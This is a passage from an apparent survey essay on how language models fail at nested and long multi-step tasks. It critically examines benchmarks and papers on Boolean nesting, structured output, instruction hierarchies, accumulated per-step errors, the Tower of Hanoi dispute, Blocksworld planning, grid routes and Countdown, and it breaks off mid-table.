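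The scores at depth 7 suggest that the model had trouble with more than the innermost operations. At length 7, every expression of this depth is a chain. If the generator chose operators and constants at random, a simple rule would get about 75% right, compared with the model's 48%. The rule uses only the outermost AND or OR, the constant beside it, and any NOTs further out. That constant settles the answer half the time, and guessing gets half of the rest.

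One possible reason is that the text is longer than what the model saw in training. GPT-2 normally learns a separate embedding for each position in its input. An expression with five two-input operators has 11 characters, so if the model used this scheme, it was never trained on position 12 or beyond. In longer expressions, the final operator is at one of these untrained positions. This would also explain why accuracy drops sharply just past the training length.

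### Whether the number of layers sets the limit

A Transformer processes its input through a fixed number of layers. According to He, the failure occurs because each layer can resolve only one level of nesting, so a model with four layers can't handle tasks nested more than four levels deep.

The paper's own comparison of model sizes counts against the idea that the number of layers sets the limit. If it did, the eight-layer models should have done better than the four-layer models at depths 6 to 8. Instead, accuracy fell in nearly the same way in both from depth 5 to depth 10, never differing by more than one percentage point. The paper takes this similarity as evidence that larger models also rely on surface patterns. That may be right, but it would mean the models failed before they ran out of layers.

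The other evidence comes from estimating the answer a six-layer model would give if it stopped after each layer. For an expression of depth 2, the score for the correct answer reached 0.89 at layer 3. For expressions of depth 3, 4 and 5, it stayed below 0.7 until layer 5, where it rose to between 0.85 and 0.98. The model therefore needed somewhat more layers for expressions deeper than 2, but it needed the same number for depths 3, 4 and 5.

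These expressions were also a poor choice for the analysis because the model could have answered correctly without resolving the nesting. In each one, the last operation is an OR whose left input is either 1 or "1 OR 1", so the answer is 1 whatever the nested part on the right evaluates to.

Theory also gives reasons to doubt a rule of one layer per level. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that, for some problems that look sequential, the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the input length. One is finding whether a path connects two points in a network. A solver can join short stretches into longer ones instead of following the path link by link, much as it can regroup a long sum.

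Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, got a very different result from nested Boolean expressions. An ordinary Transformer with a fixed number of layers trained on depths 1 to 8 and averaged 97% on greater depths. A smaller model that applied the same layer repeatedly stayed above 90% at depth 14. Chen's models encoded the relative distance between symbols, which may have helped them with longer text, and they trained on deeper expressions than He's. Random Boolean expressions often have irrelevant inner parts, so 97% may overstate how much nesting the model resolved. Still, a Transformer with a fixed number of layers doesn't have to fall to chance just past its training depth. (Zhang and colleagues also found, in their nested plans, that the depth a model could solve followed its training depth and not its number of layers.)

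### Nested logic with written reasoning

An agent normally writes out intermediate results, which He's model could not do. *Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, tests whether writing them out is enough to handle nested formulas in propositional logic, the logic of statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "if". General-purpose language models struggled with highly nested formulas even after fine-tuning. They also struggled when they wrote long chains of reasoning or reviewed their own answers. Small mistakes in the chain carried through to the final answer.

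That result makes it unlikely that the lack of written reasoning explains all failures on nested logic. But it does not separate the effect of depth from the effect of length, because a deeper formula usually takes more written steps.

The workshop paper also reports that large models trained from scratch on many formulas of limited depth showed mild signs of depth extrapolation, but did not learn compact solutions that would have solved the problem perfectly. An earlier workshop paper, *Depth Extrapolation of Decoders Trained on Nested Structures*, reports a similar gap for completing nested brackets. It constructs a model by hand that fits a single training sequence and provably completes brackets at any depth. Networks trained on examples did not learn such a solution; they did well near their training depth but failed further from it.

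Written reasoning can even make long problems harder. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) built a dataset of more than 23 million logical statements with proofs. They fine-tuned some models to write a proof before judging a statement true or false, and others to answer immediately. They trained both groups on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

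The models that wrote proofs usually did better on the most varied kinds of statement. They did worse on statements about the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole has at least two), by as much as 50 percentage points for a model with 7 billion parameters. Overall, they tended to make fewer wrong judgments, but they often failed to finish their proofs and so gave no answer.

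Tong and colleagues measure the depth of the pigeonhole statements by counting all the steps in the search for a proof, including dead ends, so their measure is closer to length than to nesting. The statements also differ in content from one set to the next. The experiment shows that long written solutions can fail in ways that short answers don't, but it doesn't isolate the effect of nesting.

### Nested output

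Agents also have to produce nested structures, for example when they fill in the arguments of a tool call. *Structure-BiEval* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on this. A program describes existing data in plain sentences, such as "Under the path root/users/name, there exists a node with value 'Alice'". The model has to write the data in a given format, such as JSON, which marks nesting with brackets. A second program compares the model's output with the original data.

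One of the two scores measures content. It treats each value, together with its full path, as one item, and divides the number of items the two versions share by the number that occur in either. The other counts the insertions, deletions and renamings needed to turn one tree into the other, relative to the size of the larger tree. Output that the program can't parse gets zero on both.

Llama-3.1-70B's content score was 0.93 on simple data and 0.69 on nested data. The score of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, fell from 0.94 to 0.31. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training for step-by-step reasoning may have weakened the model's ability to track nested structures.

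The scoring may be a simpler explanation for part of the drop. Suppose a model writes ten values and puts one in the wrong place. Its output and the correct one share nine of 11 distinct items, for a score of 0.82. If all ten values are inside one section and the model puts that section in the wrong place, it has still made only one mistake, but every path changes and the score is 0. A missing comma also reduces the score to 0, and larger outputs have more places to omit one. Zhao and colleagues do not describe matching the simple and nested data for size.

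On hierarchical data, DeepSeek-R1 also scored lower than DeepSeek-V3.1 on a standard measure of word overlap with the originals (0.84 versus 0.96). Misplaced brackets would hardly affect that measure, so some of R1's output may have been incomplete or missing.

A comparison of flat and nested tasks has to keep the format fixed, because format also affects scores. In the benchmark's table results, DeepSeek-V3.2's content score was 0.97 in Markdown and 0.63 in HTML, a more verbose format, even though the nesting was the same. That drop is larger than Llama's drop from simple to nested data.

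### Nested instructions

*IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) tests whether models can follow instructions that apply to parts of an answer. A prompt might ask for a report with three sections, two subsections in the first, and a particular word in one of those subsections. Nested requirements are common in practice. Of 606 prompts that specified a structured format, all taken from public software projects, 68% had at least one.

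The benchmark has 600 prompts, 150 at each depth from 0 to 3. At depth 0, the answer is plain text and the requirements apply to all of it. At greater depths, they apply to fields or sections, which can be nested. A program checks every requirement. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which a model met every requirement, followed by the percentage of individual requirements it met.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
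|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7 / 95.2 | 49.3 / 59.8 | 43.3 / 59.7 | 35.3 / 66.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7 / 93.0 | 42.0 / 60.3 | 28.0 / 56.7 | 22.7 / 61.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7 / 80.4 | 38.0 / 43.9 | 14.0 / 20.5 | 6.0 / 7.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0 / 71.0 | 5.3 / 42.4 | 2.0 / 35.7 | 2.7 / 31.4 |

In Mao and Chen's tests, the share of fully correct answers falls for every model as nesting deepens, and they conclude that depth sharply reduces accuracy. But deeper prompts also tend to have more requirements. Their example at depth 0 asks only for lowercase text, while their example at depth 3 has six requirements, including a list of exactly three different items with the second in lowercase. A model that met each requirement 90% of the time, regardless of nesting, would satisfy 90% of prompts with one requirement and 53% of prompts with six.

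The figures for individual requirements fit this explanation for the two strongest models. GPT-5.5 met 60% of requirements at depth 1 and 67% at depth 3, and Claude's rate hardly changed. Gemini's rate fell from 44% to 8%, so its decline can't come only from the number of requirements.

All the models did much worse at depth 1 than at depth 0. The prompts at depth 1 introduce nesting, but they also introduce structured formats such as JSON and Markdown. If the checker can't find a section, every requirement inside it fails. In Mao and Chen's worked example, the checker reads the whole answer as JSON, so a polite sentence before a correct JSON object would make every requirement fail.

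Failures of this kind may account for most of the lost points. Across all seven models Mao and Chen tested, the hardest type of requirement, an exact number of characters, had a pass rate of 54%, and 30 of the 35 types had rates above 81%. Yet the models met only 22% to 65% of requirements overall. The most likely explanation is that the rates by type leave out requirements whose section the checker couldn't find.

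A fairer flat condition would use the same format and number of requirements as the nested one. For example, the flat prompt could ask for a JSON object with six fields and set one requirement for each. The nested prompt could use the same fields and requirements but put some fields inside others.

### What a gap can establish

Suppose an agent solves 90% of flat tasks with twelve tool calls and 50% of chains with twelve calls, with the same tools, wording and answer format. Each task counts as solved only if all twelve results are right. This would show that the agent has more difficulty when calls depend on earlier results, even if nobody knows what was in its training data.

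If an agent does worse on chains than on flat tasks of the same length, the gap alone would not show why. The agent might choose the wrong call, copy a result incorrectly, or handle each call less well when the values are unfamiliar. Researchers would need to measure the individual steps to separate these errors from a failure to combine steps. The agent may also have seen many more flat tasks than chains in training. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same number of calls, one with only flat tasks and the other with chains as well. If the second copy had no gap, the first copy's gap would come from its training and not from a fixed limit of the model or harness.

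A small gap between flat and nested tasks is also ambiguous, because an agent can use shortcuts on nested tasks. Chen removed one shortcut from a task about family relations. The model reads a shuffled list of facts about parents and children, then judges whether two people have a stated relation. Each step in the chain moves up or down one generation. After an even number of steps, the two people must be an even number of generations apart, so a model could reject many wrong answers by counting steps. Chen therefore used wrong answers that passed this check, such as "grandparent" where the right answer was "sibling". The model that applied one layer repeatedly was trained on chains of two to five steps. Given enough repetitions, it scored at least 66% at six and seven steps, but it scored close to chance at nine.

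Chen measured shortcuts directly in another task. The model had to say whether a path connected two points, and information could travel only one link each time the model applied its layer. After one application, a model cannot detect a path of 12 links, so without shortcuts it should score 50%. Models trained with a reward for a correct answer after every application scored 65% to 69%, while a model trained only on the final answer scored 50%.

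## Telling accumulated errors from failures to combine steps

An agent that makes occasional errors on individual steps has more chances to fail on a longer task, even if it has no trouble combining steps. Before concluding that the agent combines steps poorly, researchers need to know how often it would fail from those individual errors alone.

### The independence baseline

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happens on the other steps, and a single wrong step makes the whole task fail. The agent then completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 98% of steps right completes 82% of ten-step tasks and 36% of fifty-step tasks.

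Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to find the longest task H that an agent can complete with a chosen success rate s:

H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with 98% accuracy per step has a 50% success rate on tasks of about 34 steps, and one with 99% accuracy has the same success rate on tasks of about 69 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the task length an agent can handle at a given success rate, so a small difference between two agents on short tasks can become a large one on long tasks.

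The composition gap is this baseline minus the agent's success rate on whole tasks. If the agent with 98% accuracy completed only 20% of fifty-step tasks, its composition gap would be 16 percentage points.

The estimate of p has to come from steps that the agent attempts separately. Huang and colleagues report per-segment pass rates of 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.74 for GLM-5.3-Flash on their terminal tasks. Over six segments, the formula gives 46% and 16%, and the models passed all six in 47% and 16% of runs. These figures would agree even if the segments were not independent. Each segment's rate is the share of runs reaching it that pass it, so the six rates multiply to the share of runs that pass all six. The 0.88 is the geometric mean of the six rates, so raising it to the sixth power returns the same share, apart from rounding.

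To measure a composition gap, researchers could instead start the agent on each segment from the state the reference solution has reached by then, and multiply the agent's pass rates on the segments.

### When steps are not independent

An agent can beat the baseline because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose it gets every step right in half of its tasks and 96% of steps right in the other half. Its average is still 98%, as before, but it completes 56% of fifty-step tasks instead of the baseline's 36%. An agent can also beat the baseline by noticing and correcting its mistakes.

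Other dependencies push success below the baseline. An agent may become less accurate as its context fills up, even if the steps are unrelated, so it would have a composition gap on flat tasks too. A step can also be easier by itself because the prompt is shorter and says exactly what to do. A gap therefore shows that something goes wrong when steps occur together, but the cause could be length, distraction or a failure to pass on a result.

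### A running sum with the plan supplied

An agent can also fail a long task because it plans badly or lacks necessary knowledge. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that removes both causes. They gave models a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so the task tests only execution. The additions form a one-sided tree, so depth grows with every turn while the pending load stays at two.

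Seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters gave their totals without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If each turn independently had a 99% chance of being right, 86% of runs would get through 15 turns without a mistake.

The models fell below the baseline because their accuracy per turn declined during the run. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline isn't just due to old mistakes being carried forward.

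Models may become less accurate over a long task because the growing text makes each turn harder, or because they make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. To tell these apart, one experiment replaced the models' past answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Both explanations were partly right. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. But adding errors to the history lowered accuracy for models of every size. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more.

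Qwen3 models that reason before each answer did not have this problem, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning made them less likely to continue a pattern, or because their earlier reasoning does not stay in the context. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that do not reason first, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. The size of a composition gap can therefore depend on what the harness keeps in the context.

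The experiment produced a large gap even though the models never had to work out how the steps fit together. Sinha and colleagues conclude that researchers have mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning. This reasonably explains the decline over many turns, but the models may also have had trouble combining operations. They were much more accurate when they only looked up numbers or only added them than when they did both.

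Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and searched for the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, no model handled more than six words. Among the leading reasoning models of 2025, GPT-5 handled 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120. If errors were independent, this would mean one error in about 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in about 540 for Gemini. A solver can add the numbers in any grouping, so these results are about length more than depth.

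### Scoring the parts and the whole

Slips have little chance to accumulate over only two steps, so a large gap on a two-step task is harder to attribute to them. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that each require one commonsense choice and one arithmetic operation. In one of them, the user has 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and wants to store all electrical items in a weatherproof cabinet. The question is how many items go in, and the answer is five.

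Each question comes with two simpler versions. One asks which of the tools go into the cabinet. The other names the drill, the cords and the leaf blower, and asks only how many there are. Alazraki and colleagues tested 61 open models on the 180 test questions. The median model answered more than 85% of each simpler version correctly. It got both versions right for nearly 75% of questions, but answered only 42% of the combined questions correctly.

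The table gives percentages of correct answers for four of the models and for people without specialist training.

| | Choice alone | Arithmetic alone | Both right separately | Combined question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9 | 96.1 | 90.0 | 73.3 |
| Mixtral 141B | 95.6 | 95.0 | 90.6 | 66.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 94.4 | 95.6 | 90.0 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1 | 83.9 | 68.3 | 33.3 |
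| People | 84.4 | 89.4 | 78.9 | 82.8 |

Alazraki and colleagues measured the gap between the last two columns, which averaged 29 points across 16 representative models. People had no gap, but different people answered the three versions of each question, so their "both right" figure does not describe individuals.

This method doesn't assume that the two steps are independent, because it checks both steps of the same question. That matters on Bamboogle, an older set of questions that each require two facts. The 16 models knew both facts in 53% of cases and answered 52% of the combined questions, a gap of about one point. They averaged 69% on each fact, so multiplying would give a baseline of 48%, below their score on the combined questions. That baseline is too low because a model that knows one of the facts often knows the other, and because the averages mix strong models with weak ones.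 On MultiArith, where both steps are arithmetic, the gap was below one point.

The models could therefore combine two steps of the same kind. Alazraki and colleagues argue that the models struggle to mix common sense with arithmetic because such questions are rare in training data. As evidence, they cite their finding that the wording of the combined questions was slightly less predictable to the models than that of the simpler versions.

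They also ruled out some simpler explanations. The combined question is longer than the question about the choice, so they added the irrelevant numbers to the shorter one. Accuracy fell, but much less than on the combined questions. The combined question also doesn't mention that there is a choice to make first, so a model might just add up all 18 tools. When they prompted the models to write and answer follow-up questions before the final answer, the average gap fell only from 29 to 27 points.

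Their evidence from neurons, the network's basic units, is weaker. In Llama 3.1 8B, 39% of the neurons that mattered for the combined questions also mattered for the arithmetic, but only 3% also mattered for the choice. They conclude that the model fails to use its common-sense neurons. However, the method identifies neurons by their effect on the correct answer, and the combined and arithmetic questions have exactly the same answer and nearly the same wording. The overlap between those two would probably be high even in a model that combined both steps well.

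The gap may also be smaller in other models. Alazraki and colleagues ran a preliminary test of closed models, with fewer questions for the OpenAI models. OpenAI's o3-mini got 88% on each step and 72% on the combined questions, only five points below the independence baseline of 77%. GPT-4o scored 68% on the combined questions, above its baseline of 55%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still had a gap of about 16 points. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier. Among the open models, a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer may have cut off some models that reason at length. OpenThinker2 32B, a reasoning model, got only 71% of the single arithmetic operations right, which suggests a problem with its output more than with its arithmetic.

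Scoring the parts of a realistic task is harder because an agent may never reach the later parts. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gives partial credit for subtasks in terminal tasks that take an average of 239 turns. The best of 17 models, Grok 4.5, earned at least 95% of the credit on 28.3% of tasks, and the average model did so on 6.4%. Many runs made partial progress and then ran out of time, while others stopped early because the agent incorrectly treated the task as finished. Partial credit measures how far an agent got, but it cannot supply the baseline because a subtask that the agent never attempted counts as a failure, even if the agent could have done it.

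### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument over accumulated errors concerns the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The solution is nested. To move eight disks, the player moves the top seven to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, and moves the seven on top of it. Moving seven disks requires moving six twice, and so on down to one.

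A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk adds one level of nesting and roughly doubles the length. Even an agent with a constant error rate per move will therefore seem to fail suddenly as the number of disks grows. The table gives the chance of a perfect solution at two levels of accuracy per move, assuming independent errors.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move |
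|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues asked reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, for the full list of moves in this and three other puzzles. Those models are now several generations old. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy soon fell to zero. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of eight-disk puzzles and none with nine. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

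#### Objections and replies

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) blamed the design of the experiment. It cited outputs in which a model described the pattern of moves and then stopped, explaining that the full list would be too long. A grader that requires every move would count this as a failure to reason. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. The puzzle involves moving pairs of people across a river under restrictions on who may be left together. It is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so a model would fail whatever it answered.

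In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, though they called these puzzles unsuitable rather than unsolvable. In reply to the objection that the puzzles were impossible, they said the models had already failed with three pairs, where a solution exists and takes only 11 moves. The objection was correct, but accuracy still drops when the impossible puzzles are excluded.

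They also dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, and argued that output limits could not explain the failures at seven or eight. The arithmetic supports this argument, since the solution for eight disks takes about 2,500 tokens at roughly ten tokens a move, and the models could write 64,000. For 12 disks, listing the moves would take about 41,000 tokens, which leaves much less room for reasoning. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with up to eight disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no model reached the limit.

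In failed eight-disk solutions, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50. A model might still stop early, but that alone would not explain these failures, because a correct but incomplete list contains no illegal moves.

Another objection was that models choose each token partly at random, so a long list is bound to include an unlucky choice. Shojaee and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely token, and it still failed with eight or more disks. This rules out random choice as the main cause, but not accumulated errors, because a model's most likely token can also be wrong.

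#### Whether a constant error rate fits

An agent with a constant error rate is as likely to make a mistake on any early move as on any later move it reaches, so the early first errors that Shojaee and colleagues take as evidence of a deeper limitation do not directly show one. Their results can, however, be used to check whether the error rate was constant.

If we cautiously take "near-perfect" to mean that Claude solved 95% of five-disk puzzles, its accuracy per move would be about 99.8%. At that rate, it would solve about 66% of eight-disk puzzles, and its first error in the rest would come around move 120 on average. Instead, it solved almost none and usually went wrong before move 50. The composition gap is therefore real, because Claude was less accurate per move on the larger puzzle, even early in its list of moves.

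This does not show that nesting caused the gap. The larger puzzle also has more disks to track, and the model may have written out less of its working. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models knew the plan, because they followed it correctly for many moves, but failed while carrying it out.

Shojaee and colleagues tested this by putting a solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt. Accuracy did not improve, which surprised them because following a procedure should be easier than discovering one. But if the models already knew the procedure, repeating it would add nothing. To address this, they repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again saw no improvement. However, the procedure for that puzzle involves trying possible moves and backtracking from dead ends, so the model still had to search for the solution and the test did not isolate execution.

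#### Later results

In November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reported a perfect solution of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with more than a million moves, about what 20 disks require. The harness used a separate model call for each move, discarded answers that showed signs of trouble, and repeated each call until one answer led by a set number of votes. With voting, models can therefore make individual moves reliably enough to solve puzzles far beyond the point where accuracy fell to zero. The result does not show that a model could produce the whole sequence in one answer, because each call had to produce only one move.

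*LEAD* (2026) makes a more direct comparison. It gives a model the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, then has the model either work through many moves in one context or make each move from a prompt containing only the current position. Both conditions use the same strategy, so a difference in accuracy would come from what else is in the context.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. They again report sudden drops in accuracy, often of more than 50%, at a size that depends on the puzzle. They expected accuracy to decline gradually if a model follows a real procedure and abruptly if it relies on familiar patterns. For the Tower of Hanoi, this expectation contradicts their own formula, which raises the accuracy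 per move to the power of the number of moves and so predicts a sharp collapse. A model that followed the right procedure with 99% accuracy per move would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles but only 8% of eight-disk puzzles.

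## Planning tests with longer routes and deeper search

In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, the instructions specified what to do at every turn. A planning task gives only a starting situation, a goal and the permitted moves, so the model has to find the steps itself. A move that looks sensible can rule out a solution several steps later, and each extra step multiplies the number of possible sequences of moves.

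The number of possible expressions grows quickly in Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle from Zhang and colleagues' study of searches. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, use a version in which the player must use every given number exactly once. By their count of the possible patterns, three numbers can form at most 108 different expressions, four at most 2,304, and six at most about 2.5 million. Calculating a six-number expression takes only two and a half times as many operations as calculating a three-number one, but finding the right expression by trial and error could take more than 20,000 times as many attempts.

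Not every planning task requires this much search, because some have a simple method that works at any size.

### Blocksworld with more blocks

Blocksworld is a standard test in planning research. The solver starts with labelled blocks stacked on a table and moves one block at a time, always from the top of a stack, until the stacks match a goal.

Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a small model, Gemini 1.0 S, on shortest plans for problems with 3 to 7 blocks. It solved 96% of new problems of that size, 82% of problems with 8 or 9 blocks, and 34% of problems with 8 to 20. Part of the drop came from the larger problems being harder. Models trained on 8–9 and 8–20 blocks solved 93% and 67% of the problems in their own ranges, so training on smaller problems lowered the score by about 11 points in the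 first range and 33 in the second. Most illegal moves came early in the plans, which is consistent with a constant error rate, as with the Tower of Hanoi.

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), Emami, Qiang and Graf ran a similar test on Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on a conventional planning program's plans for problems with three to five blocks. The model then solved nearly all new problems of that size, but only 59% of those with six blocks, 31% with seven and 6% with ten. These figures are averages over three training runs, whose results differed widely.

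The choice of training examples mattered as much as their size. When Emami and colleagues trained the model on random sequences of legal moves, it solved none of the larger problems, although more than half of its plans contained only legal moves. Random moves often undo each other, so the sequences rarely got far from their starting positions. Training on random sequences that never returned to an earlier position raised success on six-block problems to 53%.

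General-purpose models can now solve far larger problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025, later updated), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 45 Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. It solved 34, compared with 29 for the best of three planning programs. But Blocksworld can be solved with almost no search by putting every block on the table and then building the goal stacks from the bottom up, and Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often used this method. When they replaced all the names with random strings, Gemini still solved 31 problems, but its written reasoning showed that it had recognised the puzzle.

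The recipe is less useful when the plan has to be as short as possible. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) report in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* that Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for problems with more than 100 goal blocks, but in that series it solved only about 58% of problems, and only 21% with a shortest plan. When each stack held two goal blocks, which made the order of the moves matter more, it solved about as many problems, but only 10% with a shortest plan. Neither this study nor the one by Corrêa and colleagues can show extrapolation, because nobody outside Google knows what sizes of problem Gemini trained on.

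### New maps and longer routes

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that ran the proof experiments, avoided this problem in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* by training small models from scratch. Their maps are grids of points with some links between neighbours blocked. Each question names two points, and the model answers with the compass directions of a shortest route, such as "E E S E", without writing any reasoning. Each move starts where the last one ended, so a route is a chain.

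The models were first trained on 10 million random walks over all the maps, including the test maps. After this stage they always produced legal routes but never the shortest ones. Tong and colleagues then fine-tuned them on shortest routes of up to 20 moves, all on one map of 2,000 points.

On three other maps, the best model found a shortest route more than 90% of the time when the route was no longer than those in training. Its training included random walks on these maps, which showed which points were linked, but the shortest routes in training all came from a separate map that shared no points with them. The model therefore could not have copied pieces of memorised routes.

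Longer routes were much harder on both the training map and the new ones. Accuracy fell to 77% for routes of 21 to 30 moves and 53% for routes of 31 to 40. The random walks were much longer than the training routes, so untrained text positions probably did not cause these failures, though they may have caused those in He's Boolean grid.

### Recursive instability

Tong and colleagues tested whether accumulated errors could explain the decline by cutting each long route into two pieces of at most 20 moves and asking the model for each piece separately.

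| | 21–30 moves | 31–40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| A single piece correct | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Both pieces correct | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Whole route correct when both pieces were | 81.1% | 58.9% |

The composition gap, calculated here as the second row minus the third, grows from 7 to 27 points, while accuracy on the parts hardly changes. Tong and colleagues attribute this to recursive instability, meaning that the model can solve the parts but cannot reliably keep applying the same rule over a longer route.

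Some of the gap could also come from the harder search rather than from difficulty in joining the pieces, because cutting a route in two gives the model a point in the middle that it would otherwise have to find. Accepting any legal route to the destination raised accuracy but did not remove the decline. Some of the routes that failed the stricter scoring were therefore legal detours, while others used a blocked link or never reached the destination.

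Tong and colleagues also trained a classifier to estimate the remaining distance to the destination from the model's internal activity. On a new map, it chose the correct two-move band 86% of the time. A model that tracks this distance could pick moves that reduce it, which would work on any map. Such a model might still fail beyond 20 moves, because fine-tuning never required it to track a greater distance. Tong and colleagues did not test the classifier on longer routes.

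### Data, reinforcement learning and extra attempts

Success on new maps depended mainly on how much of the training map the questions covered. When the training questions used only 4% of the map's points, pairing each start with more destinations raised success from 8% to 29%. With 32% of the points, the same change raised it from 47% to 91%. For the same small number of examples, using more questions also worked better than using more answers per question. One answer per question gave 94% success, while 32 answers per question gave 82%. No amount of training data on short routes prevented the decline on longer ones.

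Tong and colleagues raised success on 30-move routes to nearly 90% by adding routes of 32 or 34 moves, which made up about 1% of the training data. Adding routes of 22 or 24 moves helped little, even when they made up 12% of the data, and adding routes of 80 moves made the results worse. The improvement shows that a network of this size can learn 30-move routes, so the original limit came from the training data. It does not show extrapolation, because the added routes were longer than the test routes.

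Reinforcement learning did not raise the limit. Tong and colleagues rewarded a partly fine-tuned model for each shortest route it found, using the same training questions. The model remained stable through 20 passes over the data, whereas prolonged fine-tuning made the other models worse. But it never outperformed the best fine-tuned model on new maps or longer routes. They argue that reinforcement learning helps most when answers are easier to check than to produce, and here a program could produce correct answers for the model to imitate. The result may not apply to composed functions or agent tasks, where other researchers have used reinforcement learning.

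When the model generated ten routes and a program kept the shortest, accuracy rose at every length but still fell steeply as routes got longer. The reinforcement-learning model, also given ten attempts, only matched the fine-tuned model's accuracy with one, possibly because its attempts were less varied.

### Countdown solutions as trees

Park and colleagues chose Countdown because it lets them vary the structure of a solution without changing its length. Every solution to a four-number puzzle has three operations, but these can form different trees.

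Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 8 and 9 and the target is 14. One solution is 8 + (2 × 9) ÷ 3, which becomes a tree pattern in three steps:

1. The last operation, the addition, goes at the root. One branch is the number 8. The other is the division, which has the 3 and the product of 2 and 9 below it.
2. The order of an addition doesn't matter, so the larger branch goes first: 2 × 9 ÷ 3 + 8.
3. Letters replace the numbers: A × B ÷ C + D.

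This pattern is left-heavy, because three of the four numbers are in the left branch. Here it is beside two other patterns that reach 14 from different numbers:

| Shape | Example | Depth | Pending load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (1 + 6) × (5 − 3) | 2 | 3 |
| Left-heavy | 2 × 9 ÷ 3 + 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Right-heavy | 7 ÷ (1 − 4 ÷ 8) | 3 | 2 |

There are 18 patterns for three numbers, 96 for four and 558 for five. Ordinary puzzle generators produce mostly additions and subtractions, and in a sample of 10,000 puzzles from a widely used dataset, 18 of the 114 patterns for three or four numbers never occurred. Park and colleagues instead generated 4,000 training puzzles for almost every pattern, so that a model would not find some patterns harder just because it had seen them less often.

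### Puzzles with more numbers

Park and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three and four numbers. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and most of the reward depended on a correct final expression. Each model then made 32 attempts at every test puzzle. The table gives percentages for the 7-billion-parameter model at its best point in training.

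| | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers | 6 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts before training | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
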